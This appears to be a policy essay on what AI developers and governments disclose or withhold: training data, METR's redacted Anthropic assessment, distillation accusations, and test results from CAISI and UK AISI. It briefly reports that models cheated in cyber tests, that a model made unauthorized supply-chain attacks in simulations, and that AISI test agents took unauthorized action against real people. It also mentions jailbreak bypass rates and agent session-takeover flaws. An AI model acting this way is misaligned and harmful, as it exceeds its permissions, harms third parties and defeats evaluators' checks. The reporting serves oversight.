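Chinese developers release many of their best models as open weights, which makes them look much more forthcoming than their American competitors. They do give away the most immediately useful secret, and often a technical paper with it. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model, from December 2024, is a good example because outsiders can check part of it. DeepSeek wrote that it had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2.788 million hours of chip time. About 37 billion of the model's weights are active for any one token. A standard rule of thumb puts the arithmetic at six operations per active weight per token:

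6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Dividing the number of operations by the chip time gives about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. DeepSeek used H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. The chips would therefore have been running at a third of their peak, which is believable. The figures could still be false, but DeepSeek would have had to falsify them consistently.

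The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" put the cost of training the model at $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and trial runs. Many people still took the figure as the price of catching up with the United States. DeepSeek released V3's weights but not its training data. Outsiders can run and modify the model, but they can't tell what DeepSeek tried first, how much that cost, or which texts the model learned from.

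The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, with a maximum of 100 points. DeepSeek got 32 and Alibaba 26, both below the 46 for Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed. IBM had the highest score, 95, and Midjourney and xAI had the lowest, 14 each. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, though the researchers had also changed the questions. Training data and computing power were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Ten companies gave none of the requested information about environmental impact, such as energy use, from which outsiders could have estimated computing power.

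The European Union requires a public summary of training data even for open-weight models. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, a developer names the large public datasets it used and lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. It reports the total amount of text only as a band, the highest of which is anything above 10 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion would be reported the same way as 148 trillion. Developers can leave out individual works, the proportions in which they mixed their sources, and most details of private datasets. For licensed data, they mainly have to say whether they have licenses. A publisher can use the summary to find out whether a developer scraped its website heavily, but a competitor couldn't use it to reconstruct the data mix.

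### METR's redacted assessment

The clearest recent case of withholding training secrets involves a company, Anthropic, rather than a state. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic let the evaluator METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for this work (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

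METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

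Readers cannot verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic therefore probably removed the best current figures for the value of algorithmic secrets.

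Anthropic's explanation was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". The motive could be commercial, since those developers compete with Anthropic for customers. It could be security, since some of them are Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger. It could even be safety, since Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down.

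On November 27, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full version of METR's report on AI research and development at the company and the basis for the redactions. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4. She called the information "highly commercially sensitive" and repeated that it could help other developers move faster, but named no foreign state. She also accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, replied that day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but argued that this didn't rule out showing it to a committee.

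Byrne's second request removes most of the commercial reason for withholding the data, provided the committee can keep it confidential. If Anthropic agrees, it was probably worried about publication, but a refusal could still be commercial, because a company that gives research data to one legislature can expect requests from others. Anthropic might be more willing to share the data with Britain's AI Security Institute, which already works with it on model security, than with a group of politicians.

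Anthropic has also shown that it can publish some information of this kind. Twelve days after OpenAI released its loss figures, Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that labs rarely share such data and says he is "responding in kind"; the change was that a competitor had published first. The curve may not have been among the measures METR had to leave out. But Chinese developers can read it as easily as OpenAI can, so a fear of helping them can't have been decisive for that item.

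The items were probably not all redacted for the same reason. Details of bottlenecks would show any commercial or military rival which problems to work on next. Forecasts of future models are mostly commercially sensitive. The case for withholding an estimate of how much methods improve each year is weaker, because it reveals the rate of progress without describing any technique. The commercial reason alone looks sufficient, and the security reason is strongest for the items closest to a training recipe.

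Neither reason explains a smaller discrepancy in Anthropic's own August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two but added that it was "plausible" the true figure was higher. That added doubt could not have helped a competitor train a better model, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

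Critics disagree about how much the redactions matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer but accepts them if the alternative was no report. He thinks Congress should subpoena the redacted material, which would give the US government information it doesn't appear to have. Until the government asks for that information, Anthropic rather than the United States is withholding it.

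### From trade secret to state secret

Several laws already make company secrets a state matter. The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret, and a more serious crime to steal one to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both. While setting up a company in China, Ding had copied files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them. He evaded Google's monitoring by pasting the text into a notes app and saving it as PDFs.

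Governments also have a role in protecting weights. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal model weights and proposed five levels of security. A developer at the highest level could withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. The researchers thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach that level. An agency that vets a company's staff and warns it about spies will probably expect a say in who else sees the weights.

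Export law restricts access more directly. In January 2025, the Biden administration adopted a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but in June 2026 it used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. In 2020, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave its government a say over any sale of TikTok.

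### Accusations of copying

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI took up a complaint that American companies had been making for some time. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies say some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. Others allegedly used "transfer stations", gray-market intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. Most of this would breach the American companies' terms of use, but the agencies treat it as a threat to American technological leadership, which turns a contract dispute into a dispute between governments.

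*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the accusation "groundless". DeepSeek had given a more specific answer a year earlier, when *Nature* published the company's paper on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek told the journal's reviewers that it hadn't trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though the underlying model might have learned from AI-written text on the web. The American agencies claim that DeepSeek did target the reasoning of American models to train R1 and V3.

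The agencies' strongest claim is that copying forms "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. By volume this looks unlikely, since even 10 billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used for V3. But a small amount of good material can help a lot late in training. DeepSeek made much weaker models considerably better at reasoning by training them on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by R1. So the claimed volume is large enough to have helped a lot, but it doesn't show that the Chinese companies needed it. Many of them have also published original methods, so they don't rely only on copying.

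The agencies also judge that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying. This is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed it, and officials in Beijing could have learned of the copying by reading the American companies' complaints.

Each side holds records that could help settle the dispute and has a good reason to withhold them. American companies have logs showing who sent which queries to their models, but publishing the logs would show copiers how they are detected. Chinese companies know what is in their training data, but disclosing it would reveal how they build their models. The EU may be the first to get a partial answer, because developers must state in its data summary which models on the market generated any synthetic training data. A Chinese company that copied an American model and sells the result in Europe therefore has to disclose this or risk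 a fine.

An analyst quoted by Lim and Kok thinks Washington and Beijing could take up distillation at later meetings. If they do, other disclosures will probably become harder, because a government that believes the other side copies whatever it can access has little reason to volunteer information about how its companies train models.

### What an agreement would need to know

Most proposed agreements would require facts about training, but not training secrets. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, the two sides would need to check the number of operations. How much a developer reveals depends on how they check it. Scher and Thiergart describe one approach in which a data center keeps a register of its work and an inspector repeats part of it on machines that both sides trust. This would put the developer's code and data on those machines. Another approach is to slow the connections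 between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could still be used to answer customers' questions but couldn't usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need to visit the building but not see any code. Researchers are also working on ways to prove facts about a training run without revealing the method.

A limit on operations also gets weaker as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, then after two years a cap of 10^26 operations allows a model that would have taken 8 × 10^26 operations when the two sides signed. The two sides would have to lower the cap regularly, and they would need a current estimate of algorithmic progress to know by how much. A rough rate would be enough, without any description of the methods behind it.

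Pachocki would avoid this problem by basing limits partly on loss. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss already reflects better methods, so the limit wouldn't need lowering as methods improve. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

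Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Developers held back at one stage could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which brings problems in making models behave as intended. They could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. The figures are comparable only if everyone measures loss on the same text. OpenAI can't give its competitors the private code it used, and a shared text is useless as a test once someone trains on it. A third party would have to hold the text and run the measurements.

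Other facts could cover the faster research that worries METR. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. A government could pass on all of these without describing any training method. These facts still need checking, and Anthropic has been inconsistent about that. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits computing power between safety and capabilities. It has since said it plans to give outside evaluators access to verify such figures.

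An agreement that restricted particular methods would be harder to verify. If two countries promised not to train models that reason in a form people can't read, inspectors could not detect a violation from chip counts or loss figures. They would have to examine the model's design and watch it work. Investigators would also need direct access after a serious accident if they suspected that someone had tampered with the training data. In both cases outsiders would have to see the secret itself, and a developer and its government would be least willing to show it to a rival state.

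## Results of government tests of AI models

A government can test a model to find out what it does without learning how its developer trained it. The information from a test includes the topic, the method, the questions, the score, any working attack or dangerous answer the model produced, and the decision officials take afterwards. The case for secrecy is different for each of these, but officials often treat the result as one item that is either secret or public.

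*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a useful example because it discloses more layers of information than most such assessments. AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, and Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Layer | In the test of Kimi K3 | Main risk of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and attacking a network | Small, unless it reveals a specific suspicion |
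| Method | Ten attempts on a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens each | A developer can prepare a model for the test |
| Questions | 41 flaws from a public benchmark | Developers can train on them, which spoils the test |
| Score | 32% on that benchmark | Shows which models are worth stealing or misusing |
| Working attack | No attack code published | Anyone can use it until someone fixes the flaw |
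| Decision | None published | Shows where the government draws the line |

A test score is hard to interpret without knowing the test method. UK AISI found in 2026 that letting agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber tests. If a government publishes only a score of 32%, a reader can't tell whether the model failed or ran out of tokens.

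Test questions are worth keeping private because models tend to do better on questions that have been public for years. CAISI's test of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro included PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private. On a well-known public programming test, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, CAISI found a much wider gap, 44% to 60%. The public test's long exposure may explain the difference, or PortBench may test a skill at which DeepSeek is weaker.

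### What CAISI published about Chinese models

CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, released its first big public comparison on September 30, 2025, which NIST summarized in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results made it clear that "American AI dominates".

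On December 12, CAISI followed with results for Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The model scored 40% on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI also measured censorship and found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. On CAISI's combined scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek's model scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies its odds by about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

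UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a smaller gap, with DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the frontier. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the American one covers mathematics, science and programming as well as hacking. Outsiders can see this only because both institutes published their topics and methods.

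### The June pause and the July exception

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported a pause in CAISI's publications. The pause was to last while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's account of the story names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the pause and links the decision to fears that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

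Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". He argued in his letter that CAISI's reports help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He also pointed out that under the order the director of the NSA decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A company could therefore hand over a model and not receive the results.

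The joint report on Kimi K3 appeared on July 23, six weeks after the news of the pause. According to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, the report mainly compared Kimi K3's 32.2% with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which it didn't name. In May, CAISI had named GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 and listed their scores.

No official appears to have explained how the July report fits with the pause. The pause may have ended, or it may never have covered Chinese models. Or perhaps Britain wanted to publish and the United States agreed on condition that American companies' models stayed anonymous.

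### A secret framework of seven pages

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished its testing framework by August 1. Officials had classified the benchmarks and thresholds, while the framework itself was "not classified, but it is not public either". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It also asked which companies were participating and what legal authority the framework rested on. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on the group's behalf that the executive branch is now deciding which products companies can release, and to which customers, without oversight from Congress.

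The first batch of records arrived within two weeks and ran to 132 pages, almost all of them redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from it beyond the names of two White House technology officials who had been part of the conversation. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House that month to publish the framework.

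Protect Democracy narrowed its request in September and reached an agreement with the government. On October 30, the government nevertheless refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all. The refusal came with an index that describes each record, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through it:

- The framework is a seven-page Word document dated July 31. The government withheld it on grounds of national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of official deliberations.
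- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated May 24, is the record that covers legal authority. The government cited only the confidentiality of deliberations and legal advice.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in total, mostly consist of emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have a model before its release. The government said that it had derived these names from the companies' confidential customer lists.

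No court appears to have ruled on these grounds by early December.

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. If the August account was right that the framework was unclassified, either the government classified it later or it is applying the exemption too broadly. The account could also have been wrong. A judge could settle this by reading the seven pages in private.

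### What Britain, the EU and China disclose

Britain's institute publishes more about American models than the US government does. In 2026 it has released test results that name Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of what it publishes is unfavorable. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had.

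UK AISI doesn't publish everything about its tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 narrow hacking tasks in four levels of difficulty, so readers get the topics, the number of tasks and the pass rates. In 2024 the institute said it would publish selected results and leave out sensitive or proprietary information. In May of that year it reported on five models under the names of colors, so readers learned that all five had weak safeguards but not who had developed them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools two years of tests to show, for instance, that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. The institute generally gives the details of weak safeguards to the developer first.

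The institute has also disclosed an embarrassing incident from 2026, in which AI agents it was running in a routine cyber test took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It later published an analysis of why the model involved, Mythos 5, had done this.

Britain has less to lose from this openness than the United States would, because the models mostly belong to another country's companies. Google is an exception, since its AI laboratory has its headquarters in London. None of the institute's posts has a Google model in its title. That may only reflect what Google agreed to, but an analyst who suspects the United States of being selective should consider whether Britain is too.

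The United States used to publish this kind of result too. In April 2024 it agreed with Britain to test models jointly. The two countries' institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on them after release, in November and December 2024 respectively. The US agency reported that publicly known tricks got past the built-in safeguards of Claude, an American model, in most cases.

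The EU's AI Office doesn't appear to have published test results for any named model. In 2025 the European Commission invited outside bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help test models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The office's enforcement powers are only a few months old, so it may have few results to withhold.

Chinese practice varies by institution. The internet regulator doesn't publish companies' test results. In September 2025, however, Chinese authorities announced that 559 security researchers had attacked 15 AI products in an exercise and found 281 flaws, 177 of them specific to language models. The announcement didn't include working attacks. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory disclosed more in July 2025, when it published tests of named Chinese and American models on subjects including hacking, biology and self-replication.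 It judged that none had crossed its red lines. Chinese security agencies don't publish the results of any tests they run, and outsiders don't know how many there are.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Testing sometimes uncovers a danger that doesn't depend on the model that found it. While testing unreleased models in recent months, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. According to the companies' joint statement of December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. Deleting both models wouldn't make anyone safer, because another country's model or a good mathematician could find the same weaknesses.

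The companies ran these tests themselves, but they promptly reported the results to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices that the government issued on December 2. In one, the NSA and two other federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone warned of "a significant threat" to systems that guard sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

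Both could be true. An attack that takes a well-funded agency months of work is no danger to someone buying shoes online, but it does endanger state secrets that must be kept for 30 years, since spies can record encrypted messages today and read them later.

The companies have disclosed the topic and the remedy, which is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist quantum computers. They have withheld which algorithms are affected and how and exactly when they found the weaknesses. The statement says that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected because they rest on different mathematics. The systems those standards were designed to replace mostly depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of a related problem called the discrete logarithm, so a Chinese cryptographer reading the statement would probably look for the weaknesses there first.

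Withholding the method hinders defenders unusually little in this case, because a bank can switch to a new standard without knowing what is wrong with the old one. An engineer fixing a software bug, by contrast, has to know where it is. Suppose banks need 18 months to switch, and a rival would need 24 months to find the weakness unaided but only one month with the published method. Publishing today would leave the banks exposed for 17 months, while withholding the method would let them finish six months before the rival found the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

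The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Their statement announced no pause, but *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they have restricted access to the findings. The same week, the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. In her view, nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

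Her argument for continuing to look for weaknesses is convincing, because if a rival will find them anyway, a pause only means that defenders learn of them later. The argument applies less to publishing methods, which would help the rival find the weaknesses sooner. The NSA could reply that every new finding is another secret to guard and that a small team leaks less than a large one. That is a good reason to limit who sees the results, but a weaker reason to stop looking for weaknesses.

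The NSA also has its own motive for secrecy, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. But an agency that wanted to exploit these weaknesses for as long as possible would have kept quiet, and Chinese ministries as well as American banks could read in the December notices that it was time to switch. The public warning is fairly good evidence that the NSA put defense first. It doesn't rule out exploitation in the meantime, and neither the government nor the companies appear to have said whether allies received the details.

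### Do results guide attackers?

Published scores can save an attacker time. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts, and an attacker who knows this won't give up after the first failure. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65%. The report also disclosed that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. It came out days before Moonshot was due to make the model's weights free to download.

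Publishing the test score of a released model probably helps defenders more than criminals. Criminals can try the model themselves and quickly share what they find. The thousands of companies that have no testing laboratory can't easily find out what it can do. They could learn from the report that Kimi K3 can break into small, poorly defended networks once someone gives it initial access, and that the simulation had no active defenders.

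Publishing a high score is riskier when the model is unreleased, because outsiders can't test the model themselves and spies can learn from the score which company to steal from. The score alone is also less useful to defenders, since they can't try the model against their own systems.

States have the clearest reason to keep test results secret when the results describe a working attack, but only until someone fixes the flaw. In 2025, CAISI found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. CAISI told OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day, and the public learned about them afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a working attack could stay dangerous for as long as people use those copies.

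### Which reason fits which layer

Governments withhold test questions, and attacks that still work, both for security and to protect the integrity of the test. Britain does so even for models owned by foreign companies, which suggests that the motive isn't national advantage.

Secrecy about scores is harder to explain by security alone, because the United States has treated similar facts differently depending on which country's model they concern. In July it published a finding that a Chinese model's safeguards don't prevent attacks, but did not name the American models in the same report. This selectivity predates the worry about Mythos. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to assess both American and foreign systems, but its instruction to publish applied to Chinese ones.

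Some evidence suggests that CAISI was not concerned only with promoting American products. In May it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and it had committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. The strongest American models are also more dangerous than the Chinese ones, which is a reason to be more careful with their scores. But that would justify withholding scores mainly before release, and the American models in the July comparison included ones with publicly available versions. Advantage and security both seem to be reasons the names disappeared, and advantage alone looks sufficient to explain it.

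The framework belongs to the layers of method and decision, where the case for secrecy is weakest. Officials have defended withholding it by citing national security and saying that it is still evolving, but an evolving document can be published with a date. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works".

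The government says it can't reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. Members of Congress, however, have used or suggested classified annexes to separate secret material from the rest. On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a long report on Chinese AI models and put the secret material in a classified annex. In August, U.S. senators asked the administration to explain its policy on access to models, with "a classified annex if necessary".

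The list of trusted partners has a better claim to commercial secrecy than the criteria for becoming one, because the list would show competitors who a company's customers are and the criteria would not. According to The Next Web, the organizations that wrote to the White House complain that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while smaller developers work without knowing the rules. Officials may not intend this, but the companies that have seen the rules have little reason to press for their publication.

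Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues for evidence that someone outside the deciding agency can check. Under the order, the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, which leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, also assess the models. These centers already do classified work and don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

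Mistakes are likely enough to justify the extra time a second assessment would take. If the secret threshold is 50% on a test with 41 tasks and a model solves 20 of them, or 49%, the small number of tasks leaves a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the model's true ability could easily be above the threshold. A second assessor using different tasks would narrow that margin without having to publish any questions. Foreign governments would still not see the results, but they would have a reason to trust the decision that doesn't depend on the NSA's word.

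## Choosing how much to disclose and in what form

Even when a government could disclose something safely, it has to ask whether informing a rival would make anyone safer. Researchers who model technology races disagree about this, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much a small lead is worth.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed ability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 it considers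 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A large μ means ability matters more than recklessness. For two teams, when μ is at least e + 1, the chance of disaster is (e + 1)²/(3μ²) if each team knows only its own ability, and e/μ − e²/(3μ²) if both abilities are public. The last row of the table uses the paper's separate formulas for a small μ.

| Enmity (e) | Spread of ability (μ) | Teams don't know even their own ability | Each team knows only its own | Both abilities are public |
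|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own ability takes big risks only if it is weak, so a reckless team wins only when its rival is weak too. When abilities are public, a strong team also takes risks whenever a rival is close behind, which happens more often. The last row is an exception, because public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and the teams differ little in ability.

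Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this setup but add luck. In the earlier race, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Here the chance of winning rises gradually:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 60% of the time if m is 2, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. When m is low, luck matters a lot, so evenly matched states gain little by cutting corners. With public knowledge, a state that is far behind can also see that racing is probably pointless.

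Their historical cases include examples of both effects. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without proof. The US Air Force believed they were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated a slight lead when it launched Sputnik in 1957. The launch made President Eisenhower speed up a satellite program he hadn't treated as urgent, and the first American satellite followed four months later. The missile case is a weak test of the model, since building many missiles isn't the same as cutting corners on safety, but it is better evidence that an unproven boast can be worse than an accurate figure.

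Openness about progress in AI is most dangerous when two hostile countries are nearly level and both think a lead of a few weeks would settle the outcome. Companies now use AI models to help build the next ones, which is some reason to think small leads can grow. Openness is safer if the gap is wide, or if a country that falls behind can still catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky races, similarly finds that a laggard with low capability uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

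The United States and China fit either description, depending on the measure. The United States is far ahead in computing power, but the best Chinese models are only months behind. Declaring compute stocks therefore looks fairly safe, while regularly reporting each side's newest internal models could speed up the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warned against believing hype, at a time when many experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has made a highly decisive race easier to imagine.

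Neither model covers accident warnings or shared safety methods, which could reduce risk without revealing the gap to a rival. Both treat disclosure as complete and truthful. A policy of disclosing a state's position only when the gap is wide would also fail in practice, because the rival would soon learn to read silence as a sign of a narrow gap.

### Seven forms of partial disclosure

A government can often share only part of a piece of information. The right form of disclosure depends on what it is withholding and why.

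| Form | Suits best | Reason it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Compute stocks, sizes of military programs | Security |
| Delay | Unreleased models, test results, records of training runs | Commercial, and security if the danger will pass |
| Summary | Government test results, military error rates | Security |
| Trusted third party | Internal models, training secrets | Commercial |
| Inspection limited to agreed facts | Compute stocks at known sites | Security |
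| Sealed commitment | Figures and lists that a state will disclose later | Security or commercial, if the danger will pass |
| Proof about a computation | Test scores of closed models, facts about training | Commercial and security |

### Ranges, delays and summaries

Suppose a rival thinks a country has between 500,000 and 4 million H100-equivalent chips, and the country declares that it has between 1 and 2 million. If the rival believes the declaration, its uncertainty falls from a factor of eight to a factor of two, and its planners can prepare for a worst case of 2 million chips instead of 4 million. The declaration doesn't reveal where the chips are or how many were smuggled.

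A change in a reported range can reveal more than the reporting country intends. Suppose a country reports its stock once a year in fixed bands and moves from "1 to 2 million" to "2 to 4 million". A rival then knows that the stock passed 2 million between two known dates, which is much more precise than either band. Overlapping bands would make it harder to tell when the stock passed that level.

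Honesty is a bigger problem. A country with 3 million chips could declare "1 to 2 million" without contradicting anything the rival knows, because both 1.2 million and 3 million are within the rival's original estimate. The rival might catch the lie later if its estimate improves, which gives the country some reason to be truthful, but not much if it needs to deceive for only a year.

**Delay** works for secrets that lose their value, such as a description of a model before its release or a report on a flaw that engineers are about to fix. It works badly for compute stocks because they grow so fast. China's official total, for example, grew about 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026. If the rival knows only that a stock grew between 1.5-fold and threefold over a year, a year-old range of 1 to 2 million becomes 1.5 to 6 million today, and the uncertainty rises from a factor of two to a factor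 of four.

A delay also needs a fixed end date. Without one, an official can decide every year that it is still too soon.

A **summary** leaves out what an attacker could use, such as the questions in a test or the weather in which a targeting system fails. Whoever writes it can choose a flattering average, so the two sides should agree on the format before either has results. For example, they could promise to report how often a model's safeguards failed, as a share of all tests that year. A government that got bad results could still refuse to report, but it couldn't quietly switch to a better-looking measure.

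### Sealing a figure without showing it

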